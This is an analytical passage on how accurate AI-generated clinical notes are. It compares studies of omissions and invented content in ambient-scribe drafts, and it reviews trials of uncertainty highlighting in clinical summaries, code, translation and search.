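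Checking the note against the transcript wouldn't catch the wrong drug either. Abridge's *The Science of Confabulation Elimination* describes a program that classes a claim as "directly supported" if it precisely matches the transcript. "Verapamil 4 mg" would pass that test. In the company's example, a patient says "Prozac" and then corrects it to "Lexapro", and the program can replace the wrong drug in the draft because the transcript contains the right name. Abridge reports that its program caught 97% of unsupported claims on an internal benchmark, compared with 82% for GPT-4o. Those figures provide little information about claims that accurately repeat a recognition error.

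### Passing the doubt on to the reader

A developer could still use the recogniser's confidence scores when a language model writes the note. AWS's *MedicalScribeTranscriptItem* includes a confidence score from 0 to 1 for a word or phrase in the transcript. A program could follow the links from each note sentence to the transcript, look up the scores there, and mark the sentence if any score was low.

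If the note marked every sentence that draws on a low-scoring word, it would probably have too many marks. Suppose that 4% of the transcript's words fall below the threshold, as with the sparse marks in Kuhn's trial, and that each sentence in the note condenses 50 spoken words. If the low scores are spread at random, about 87% of the note's sentences (1 − 0.96⁵⁰) would draw on at least one low-scoring word and be marked.

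Matching individual terms would be more useful. HealthScribe also lists the medications, conditions and treatments mentioned in the conversation. A program could mark a drug name in the note only if the recogniser gave that name a low score. In the example, it would mark only "verapamil". It would still miss any drug name that the recogniser got wrong with high confidence.

Two other sources use recognition confidence earlier in the process:

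- A tutorial by the software company Respan (2026) contains sample code for a scribe that flags stretches of speech scoring below 0.85. If more than 10% of them are flagged, the code withholds the automatic note. One misheard drug in a long visit would get a flag but would not stop the note. The tutorial is not evidence that any clinic works this way.
- Naderi, Hermann and colleagues (2024), in *Towards interfacing large language models with ASR systems using confidence measures*, used confidence to decide which parts of a transcript a language model should correct, so that it would leave the probably correct parts alone. This improved the output of weaker recognisers. It gives the model a chance to fix "verapamil", but the reader still sees no mark if the model fails.

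O'Kane and colleagues list, as a possible future development, speech recognition that flags uncertain clinical terms. There seems to be no published account of a commercial scribe whose finished notes show where the recogniser had low confidence.

### How often generated text is wrong

Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025), in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, made the most detailed count of errors in consultation notes. To test prompts for their own product, they ran 18 experiments, most of them with different prompts or workflows for GPT-4, on the same 25 mock primary care consultations. Two doctors compared each of the 450 notes with its transcript, sentence by sentence, and a senior clinician settled disagreements.

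*Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) reports on real visits. During a two-month pilot in 2024, 31 physicians in California used an ambient scribe for 7,545 notes and rated 356 of the drafts.

Lin and colleagues tested summaries of hospital stays and quoted two earlier evaluations of summaries, by Kahl's team and by Williams and colleagues. The table gives each count with its denominator.

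| Study | Text checked | Omissions | Unsupported or wrong statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asgari and colleagues | 450 notes on 25 mock consultations | 1,712 of 49,590 transcript sentences (3.45%) | 191 of 12,999 note sentences (1.47%) |
| Biro and colleagues | 44 drafts by two scribes, from 11 scripted visits | 88 errors | 39 errors, including misplaced or irrelevant text |
| Taylor and colleagues | 356 drafts from real visits | 64 drafts (18%) | Invented content in 41 drafts (11.5%), misused content from the visit in 33 (9.3%) |
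| Kahl and colleagues | 147 chart summaries | 46 reports | 5 reports |
| Williams and colleagues | GPT-4 summaries of emergency visits | 47% of summaries | 42% of summaries |
| Lin and colleagues | 25 hospital-stay summaries | 5.6 per summary, among ten candidates | Not measured |

Asgari's percentages understate how much more common omissions were than unsupported statements, because omissions are given as a percentage of transcript sentences, and the transcripts had nearly four times as many sentences as the notes. There were on average 3.8 omissions and 0.4 unsupported statements per note. Unsupported statements were more likely to be "major", meaning that they could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment (44%, against 17% of omissions). But there were still more than three times as many major omissions (286) as major unsupported statements (84).

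Serious errors were more evenly divided between omissions and inventions in Taylor's pilot. Seven drafts had an omission that the physician considered a potentially serious risk, and nine had an invention of that severity. Across all error types, 19 drafts (5.3%) had at least one error that serious. The physicians usually rated a draft about four hours after the visit and used their own judgment of what belonged in it. The count would therefore miss anything the scribe left out that the physician had also forgotten.

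Mixing denominators can make studies seem to disagree more than they do. *CARE* (2026), which proposes a safety check for medical summaries, gives omission rates from 3–4% to 47%. The low end is Asgari's share of sentences, and the high end is Williams's share of summaries. Asgari's notes averaged 3.8 omissions each, so the share with at least one could easily be above 47%. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a checklist for reporting such studies, gives rates of invented content from 1.47% to 61.6%.

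The instructions given to the model also strongly affect how much the note omits. Asgari and colleagues cut major omissions from 61 to 0 across 25 notes by revising the prompts for one type of structured note. In another experiment, having the model extract a list of facts before writing the note led to 47 major omissions, compared with 24 for a simpler prompt. GPT-4 dates from 2023 and Taylor's pilot from 2024, so current scribes may do considerably better, but these older counts can't show by how much.

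Clinicians leave things out too. Asgari and colleagues cite earlier work that found an average of one error and four omissions in notes written by people. O'Kane and colleagues report that in direct comparisons, AI omitted less than clinicians but added more irrelevant or invented material. The overall quality of AI notes may still be lower. *AI Scribe Tools Inferior to Human Clinician Notes* describes a Veterans Health Administration evaluation in which notes from 11 AI scribes were consistently of lower quality than those from 18 clinicians who worked from the same recorded visits.

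### Omissions and deletions

Confidence highlighting cannot mark a deletion in dictation or an omission in a generated note, because neither leaves a word to colour. The two errors differ in how a program could find them.

A transcript should contain every spoken word, so a deleted "no" leaves a gap at a definite place, which some older recognisers could mark. A note should leave out most of what people said, so a program that looks for omissions has to decide which unused sentences mattered, and doctors can reasonably disagree about that. Asgari's consultations averaged 110 transcript sentences and 29 note sentences.

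A speech recognition error can also cause an error in the note. O'Kane and colleagues report that recognisers often miss or misrecognise short replies such as "mm-hm" and "uh-uh". Such a reply may be a patient's whole answer to a question about chest pain. If the recogniser drops it, the language model has no answer to record, and comparing the note with the transcript won't reveal the loss.

Omissions are also hard for people to find. Biro and colleagues point out that a clinician can recognise a wrong statement on the page but has to recall information that is missing from it. Recall is harder if the clinician reviews the notes after seeing several other patients.

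When a note omits something, there is no word to highlight, but a program can show the reader the missing information in sentences from the source. Lin and colleagues trained a model on past hospital stays to predict which sentences in a patient's record a clinician would include in a summary. For a new stay, the program takes the 100 highest-ranked sentences, uses a language model to check whether the draft summary covers them, and lists those the draft doesn't cover.

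In a blinded review of 25 stays, two clinicians judged the ten highest-ranked candidate omissions for each summary. On average, at least one clinician confirmed 5.6 of the ten as meaningful, compared with 3.3 when a general language model did the ranking. The clinicians judged only the listed candidates, so the review didn't measure how many omissions the program missed. The program took less than 20 seconds and cost between 3 and 13 cents per summary.

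### What clinicians change in ambient drafts

Guo, Hu and colleagues compared drafts with final versions in 200 notes by 73 clinicians at one Californian health system. They chose only notes that clinicians had edited, and sorted 713 edited passages by content. Passages could belong to several categories:

| Content of the edit | Share of edited passages |
|---|---|
| Tests, procedures and orders | 40.0% |
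| Symptoms | 30.3% |
| Medications | 27.3% |
| Diagnoses | 25.9% |
| Switching between everyday and medical terms | 7.2% |
| Degree of certainty | 4.1% |

One edit changed "Keppra one pump BID" to "Keppra 500 mg BID" (Keppra is an epilepsy drug, and "BID" means twice a day), which looks like a correction. Other edits added details the specialty needs, shortened the text or moved it to another section. The researchers had no recordings and did not verify whether the draft or the edit was right. An edit to a medication might fix a recognition error or add a dose that nobody mentioned during the visit.

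The same group interviewed 30 clinicians for *Clinicians’ rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026). Seventeen mentioned correcting inaccuracies, such as misspelled names of less common drugs or a spouse's transplant attributed to the patient. More mentioned adding detail their specialty required (25), editing for billing or legal purposes (25), and making the note more professional or quicker to read (26). These figures are counts of clinicians, not edits, so they don't show which reason caused the most changes.

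Several clinicians complained that the AI scribe removed uncertainty they had expressed. One said, "I say 'possibly this'… and the AI writes it as if it's definitive." A language model can therefore omit the doctor's doubt about a diagnosis as well as the speech recogniser's low confidence in a word. The doctor's doubt is easier to restore, because the doctor knows what they meant.

In *Consumer-to-Clinical Language Shifts in Ambient AI Draft Notes and Clinician-Finalized Documentation*, Cho, Guo and colleagues (2026) found that clinicians replaced everyday language with clinical terms in 5.8% of 71,173 pairs of draft and final sections. Changing "pain" to "myalgia" (muscle pain) counts as an edit even though the draft may have been accurate.

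### Why an edit rate is not an error rate

The two quantities share only one part:

edits = errors corrected + changes made for other reasons

errors = errors corrected + errors left in place

The number of edits a doctor makes can be a misleading measure of a draft's accuracy. Suppose two doctors receive the same draft, which contains three errors. One makes 13 edits, correcting one error and changing the style in 12 places, and signs a note that still has two errors. The other signs the draft unread, making no edits and leaving all three errors in the note.

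In Taylor's pilot, the specialty that edited its drafts most heavily was not the one that reported the most errors. Ear, nose and throat specialists changed a median of 34.4% of the words in their drafts, compared with 8.3% in family practice, yet they gave the highest possible quality score to all 26 drafts they rated. Only three of these specialists took part, and the edit figure comes from 21 notes. Among individual physicians, the average share of words changed ranged from 1.9% to 69.3%.

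Unedited drafts are just as ambiguous. In Taylor's data, physicians left 143 of 960 drafts unchanged. Fuster-Casanovas, Vidal-Alaball and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Patient and Professional Satisfaction and Documentation Time Reduction*, found that 26% of drafts in a primary care pilot in Catalonia needed no edits, and took this as a sign of high quality. Some of those drafts may well have been excellent, but others may have contained omissions that nobody noticed, and we can't tell which from the edit count.

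Edit rates are still useful for estimating how much work a scribe leaves for the clinician. Taylor and colleagues also suggest tracking how many notes are heavily edited or not edited at all, since a change could be an early sign that physicians are reviewing less carefully. A hospital would have to check a sample of notes against recordings to interpret such a change.

### The fall from 63.6% to 7.8%

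O'Kane and colleagues, discussing clinicians' review of AI drafts, cite a fall in clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8% as evidence that human review makes a difference. The figures come from Zhou's study of dictated notes, where transcriptionists who had the recording made nearly nine-tenths of the improvement before doctors saw the text. Most ambient notes have no transcriptionist, so a clinician has to do all the checking.

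Applying the whole reduction from Zhou's study to Taylor's drafts could be misleading. If 5.3% of drafts have a potentially serious error and review removes the same proportion as in Zhou's study, about 0.6% of signed notes would still have one. If review achieves only the doctors' part of the reduction (from 14.7% to 7.8%), 2.8% of signed notes would have one, more than four times as many.

Even 2.8% is not a sound estimate, because clinicians reading a raw ambient draft might catch a different share of the errors than Zhou's doctors did. The share could be larger because the easy errors are still in the draft, or smaller because more of the errors are omissions. A hospital could measure the real figure by repeating Zhou's method with an ambient scribe, comparing the recording, draft and signed note for each visit.

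## Tests of uncertainty marks on text written by language models

Doctors can miss most of the errors in an AI-written draft. PCMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* summarises a 2025 simulation by Biro's team, which also counted omissions in ambient-scribe drafts. Twenty primary care doctors from one hospital system in the Baltimore–Washington area each read 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies. Four of the drafts contained errors, and the researchers checked whether the doctors removed them before "sending" the reply. According to epocrates, a medical reference service, 13 to 15 of the 20 doctors (65% to 75%) did not deal with the errors adequately.

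The simulation did not compare marked drafts with unmarked ones, so it provides only a baseline. But because doctors missed so many errors, a trial of marks could be fairly small. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the share of errors fixed from 30% to 50%, researchers would need about 90 opportunities to fix an error in each group. Twenty-three doctors per group with four faulty drafts each would be enough, though the trial would need somewhat more doctors if some are much more careful than others.

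### Clinicians reviewing flagged summaries

*CARE* reports a small randomised trial of flags on medical summaries that a language model had written from consultation transcripts or hospital records. Three clinicians each reviewed 25 summaries. They highlighted important information that was missing and then edited the summary. In 37 of the 75 reviews, they saw red flags on summary sentences that the source might not support, and blue flags on source sentences that the summary might have wrongly left out. In the other 38, they saw no flags.

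The flags came from a second model that compared the summary with its source and scored each sentence, not from the summarising model's own probabilities. This made the program an error checker with access to the original, so it could also flag omissions.

| | Without flags | With flags |
|---|---|---|
| Omissions highlighted by the clinician or flagged by the program | 50.4% | 79.0% |
| Omissions highlighted by the clinician | 50.4% | 60.3% |
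| Minutes per review | 11.4 | 11.3 |

The paper's main result is the rise to 79.0%, but a flagged omission counts as covered even if the clinician ignored the flag. The clinicians' own detection rose by 9.9 percentage points, which could have been chance (p = 0.08 in a one-sided test). The clinicians also differed greatly. Without flags, one found 70% of the omissions and another found 20%.

Better detection did not clearly improve the edited summaries. In a GPT-5 check of 70 of them, editing had reduced the omission rate by about 12 percentage points both with and without flags. One clinician rewrote most of the summaries from scratch and so relied less on the flags.

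Another weakness of the trial is that all three clinicians were co-authors of the paper. The trial also used GPT-5 to determine which omissions counted, and only 17.7% of the blue flags were correct by that standard. The clinicians' own highlights did no better (15.2%), so the low figure may be partly because GPT-5's criteria for what a summary must include were stricter than theirs.

### Three experiments outside medicine

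The other experiments come from programming, translation and web search. They provide more evidence about marks based on a model's own uncertainty, although their participants were not checking clinical notes.

Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough*, gave 30 programmers at a large technology company three short Python tasks, each with a solution by OpenAI's Codex model that contained errors. Each programmer corrected one solution without marks, one with marks on tokens to which Codex had given a probability below about 0.69, and one with marks on tokens that people were likely to change. The two kinds of marks covered about the same amount of text. The programmers had up to ten minutes per task.

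The researchers predicted the changes by first having other programmers correct the same solutions. Six people worked on each solution, and the program marked tokens that at least four of them had edited. This "edit model" had an advantage that no ordinary product would have, because its marks were based on corrections people had already made to the same text.

In the translation experiment by Sarti and colleagues, the 24 professionals translated from English into Italian or Dutch by editing a machine's draft. Six worked without highlights, and six with each of three kinds:

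- Uncertainty highlights marked words whose probability varied most when the researchers ran the translation model ten times with random parts switched off.
- A separate model, trained on errors that people had identified in other translations, produced the second kind.
- The third kind marked words that at least two of three other translators had changed in the same draft, much like the edit model for code.

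In *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making*, Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2025) tested colour-coded answers from a search tool based on GPT-3. They asked 120 online workers to choose the car with more cargo space for its length in each of three pairs. One group saw plain answers. A second saw numbers in red if the model had given them a probability of 50% or less, and a third also saw the remaining numbers in green. The tool usually gave correct figures for the first two pairs. For the third, its first answer often contained a wrong figure that the model had given a low probability.

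An earlier experiment by the same team shows why they wanted a warning. On a car comparison the language model tended to get wrong, 47% of people using the model chose the right car, compared with 93% of those using an ordinary search engine. Yet both groups rated their results about equally reliable.

This table gives the main results for accuracy and time, including those from the clinicians' trial:

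| Text and marks | Measure of accuracy | Without marks | With marks | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical summaries, flags from a second model | Omissions highlighted by clinicians | 50% | 60% (not significant) | 11.4 minutes without, 11.3 with |
| Code, low probability | Tests passed | 38% | 30% (not significant) | 9.3 minutes without, 9.6 with |
| Code, predicted edits | Tests passed | 38% | 50% (not significant) | 9.3 minutes without, 8.6 with |
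| Translation, three kinds of highlights | Planted errors fixed | 44% | 60% to 63% | No consistent difference |
| Search answers, red only | Right choice on the third pair | 26% | 53% (significant) | Some extra time |
| Search answers, red and green | Right choice on the third pair | 26% | 58% (significant) | Some extra time |

The effect of highlights on the translators' speed differed by type of text, which the average does not show. The researchers compared each translator's speed with highlights to their speed in a later session without them. With highlights, two-thirds of the translators were slower on medical abstracts, some taking twice as long, and two-thirds were faster on social media posts, some by a factor of three. Sarti and colleagues suggest that a marked medical term may lead the translator to check terminology, while an awkward phrase in a post is quick to fix. If so, marks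 on medical terms that need looking up could also slow doctors down.

### Whether marks redirected attention

In Vertanen and Kristensson's dictation trial, people found more of the errors that the program had marked. The experiments on generated text mostly had the same result, but only when the marks fell on something readers thought was worth changing.

In the code experiment, programmers changed or deleted 46.5% of the tokens that the edit model would have marked when there were no marks, and 64.7% when those tokens were marked. For tokens with low probabilities, marking increased the share only from 23.2% to 26.1%. Programmers apparently did not edit code that looked right to them just because it was marked.

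Highlights often fall on text that people would change anyway. To isolate the effect of seeing them, Sarti and colleagues checked how many edits by translators who worked without highlights would have fallen inside the highlighted areas. In Dutch, highlighted text that other translators had changed was 2.6 times as likely to be edited as the remaining text when translators could not see the highlights, and 4.3 times as likely when they could. The ratio also rose for the other two kinds of highlights, so seeing highlights led the Dutch translators to concentrate more of their edits on the highlighted text.

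By contrast, the Italian translators who saw highlights edited more than twice as much text as those who did not, but the extra edits were less concentrated on the highlighted words. The highlights may have made them more critical of the whole draft. There were only three translators per language and type of highlight, so the result could also reflect the habits of a few people.

In the search experiment, marking numbers in red led more people to check the answer. Among people without marks who began with a full comparison of both cars, 2 of 19 asked a useful follow-up question on the second pair, where the answer was right, and 2 of 19 did so on the third, where it was wrong. Among those with marks who began the same way, 5 of 24 did so on the second pair and 15 of 31 on the third. About half of this group still accepted the marked answer on the third pair without a useful follow-up.

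The clinicians responded to blue flags but perhaps not to red ones. They removed or rewrote 51% of the unsupported sentences with a red flag and 58% of those without one. They changed more of the unsupported sentences overall in reviews with flags than in reviews without (56% against 47%), but the red flags can't explain this difference if the clinicians changed sentences without a red flag at least as often.

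### Weak scores and favourable tests

In dictation, marks based on imperfect confidence scores brought no clear overall gain. The result was similar for the low-probability marks in the code experiment. Programmers were no faster or more accurate with the marks than with plain text, and they rated the marks' usefulness at an average of 2.9 out of 7. One programmer said there were so many marks that "it was noise, so I completely ignored it".

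The marked tokens help to explain why. Codex often gave low probabilities to the names of new variables, which a programmer can choose almost freely. It also gave low probabilities to tokens that begin a new section of code, such as "class" and "return", even when they were correct. In one solution, the marks did not cover obvious errors such as the word "end", which is not a Python keyword, and the wrong name for the main function. The opening words of sentences in a clinical note could cause similar false alarms.

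In the search experiment, marks based on a model's own probability more than doubled the share of correct choices. This seems to contradict the dictation result, but the test conditions were very favourable to the marks. The researchers marked only measurements, which each have one right value, and set up the third task so that the error was likely to have a low probability. They also gave the model the correct measurements for later queries, so a person who asked again was likely to get the right figure.

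The search task therefore met the conditions that make marking suitable for dictation, and it met them better than most generated notes do. The error was in the text, the score was informative and a check took only one more query.

The translation results are harder to classify. All three groups with highlights fixed more planted errors than the group without them, which suggests that highlights can help even when many of them fall on acceptable text. However, other translators' ratings of the overall quality of the edited passages did not differ much between the groups. Both results may be right, since a few serious corrections could easily have little effect on a rating of the whole text.

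The planted errors probably also made the uncertainty highlights look better than they would in ordinary use. The researchers inserted the errors after the translation model had written its draft and before they computed the highlights. The model was therefore scoring changes it had not generated, such as a reversed negation, and may have given them low probabilities. The uncertainty highlights marked all 13 planted errors in both languages. A model's own mistakes could be harder to mark, because the model gave those words a high enough probability to write them. Tests that insert errors into clinical notes would have the same problem.

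Users were not enthusiastic even about the more successful highlights. Most translators said the highlights had not helped them find errors they would otherwise have missed, although results on the planted errors suggest they had. This was also true of translators who saw highlights based on other professionals' edits. User satisfaction would therefore be a poor way for a hospital to judge whether marks prevent errors.

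### Errors without a mark

Vertanen and Kristensson suspected that highlighting makes people miss more of the errors it leaves unmarked. None of these experiments clearly found this effect, but none was designed to measure it well. The search experiment could not test it at all, because the researchers made sure the error was marked.

In the published figures for code, 87.1% of unmarked tokens survived unchanged when the edit model's marks were shown, and 79.3% of all tokens did when no marks were shown. This difference does not establish that marks reduced people's attention to unmarked tokens, because the second figure includes tokens that the edit model would have marked, which people change often. A fair comparison would leave those tokens out of the second figure.

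The survival rates make this possible. With the edit model's marks, 35.3% of marked tokens and 75.3% of all tokens survived. If m is the share of tokens that were marked:

75.3 = 35.3 × m + 87.1 × (1 − m), so m ≈ 0.23

Without visible marks, the survival rate of those same tokens was 53.5%. The survival rate of the rest, s, then follows:

79.3 = 53.5 × 0.23 + s × 0.77, so s ≈ 87

About 87% of the unmarked tokens survived in both versions, so the programmers seem to have edited the unmarked code as much as they would have anyway. This comparison is approximate because the mix of tasks differed slightly between versions. A count of edits also can't show whether people read the code less carefully.

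In one task, the edit model left a real error unmarked. The solution was supposed to convert a number to base 7, but it added an extra "0" to every result. The edit model marked only the "0". Deleting it was enough to pass the researchers' tests, but the code still failed in one unusual case. Three of the nine programmers who saw these marks submitted code with the remaining fault, compared with three of ten who saw the low-probability marks and two of eleven who saw none. Those with the edit model's marks submitted the faulty code sooner, after 6.8 minutes on average, compared with 7.5 minutes for those without marks. This could mean they trusted the marks too much, but there are far too few cases to tell.

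The clinicians' trial gives a more reassuring estimate. The program flagged 56.7% of the omissions. Clinicians themselves highlighted 60.3% of all omissions, of which 22.3 percentage points were omissions without a flag. They therefore found:

- (60.3 − 22.3) ÷ 56.7, or about 67%, of the flagged omissions
- 22.3 ÷ (100 − 56.7), or just over half, of the unflagged omissions

Clinicians without flags found 50.4% of all omissions, so there is no sign that flags made clinicians overlook the unflagged ones. The comparison would be misleading if the unflagged omissions were unusually easy to find, because clinicians might then have found more of them without flags. To check this, the researchers could run the program on the summaries reviewed without flags, identify the omissions it misses, and count how many of those the clinicians found.

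Translators' edits to unhighlighted text fell in the Dutch group and rose in the Italian group, so the possible loss remains unconfirmed for generated text.

Even a complete loss of checking may matter less when people miss most errors anyway. In the dictation trial, people working from plain text found 82% of these errors, so they had a lot to lose. Biro's doctors fixed only about 30% of the errors in draft replies, so marks could lower detection of unmarked errors by 30 percentage points at most. Suppose marks raised the share of marked errors that doctors fixed from 30% to 60%, and doctors stopped fixing unmarked errors altogether. The break-even recall would be:

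30 ÷ (30 + 30) = 0.50

If the loss were ten points instead, it would be 10 ÷ (30 + 10), or 0.25.

Marks on the words of an ambient-scribe note might not reach the higher of these values. Of the 127 errors in the scribe drafts that Biro's team examined, only 39 had any text to mark. The other 88 were omissions, so a program that marked all 39 but no omissions would have a recall of 0.31. Such a program would help if the loss were ten points but would do harm if doctors stopped looking for unmarked errors. Showing information from the source that is missing from the note, as the blue flags do, could raise recall well above 0.31.

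### Scores based on what people change

The code experiment is the best evidence that a score based on people's edits can work better than a model's own probability. Programmers finished about 10% sooner with the edit model's marks than with the low-probability marks (p = 0.003). They finished 0.7 minutes sooner than with unmarked code, but this difference was smaller and the evidence for it was weaker (p = 0.066).

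The time limit probably made the saving look smaller than it was. Seventy percent of the programmers ran out of time with plain code or low-probability marks, compared with 44% with the edit model's marks. Each unfinished attempt counted as ten minutes, however much longer the work would have taken. But the edit model had been built from corrections to the same code. A model predicting edits to new code would make more mistakes and might save no time.

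In translation, highlights based on other translators' edits had only part of this advantage. They matched the participants' own edits significantly better than the other two kinds did, but translators who had them fixed about as many planted errors as those with uncertainty highlights and were not consistently faster. More accurate highlights therefore don't guarantee a better result. The comparison also differs from the one for code because the uncertainty highlights measured how much the model's probabilities varied across runs, which can be more informative than a single probability.

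No study has tested uncertainty marks on model-written clinical notes with readers. Lybarger's 2017 study measured how well a program predicted clinicians' edits to dictated notes, but not whether showing the predictions helped anyone. Clinicians also edit ambient drafts for billing and style, so a developer training such a program on those drafts could have reviewers compare a sample of edits with the recordings and use only the edits that corrected an error.

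The base 7 task shows why such a program could still miss the errors that clinicians overlook. The edit model marked the extra "0", which most of the earlier programmers had changed, but it marked nothing that would have led a reader to the remaining fault.
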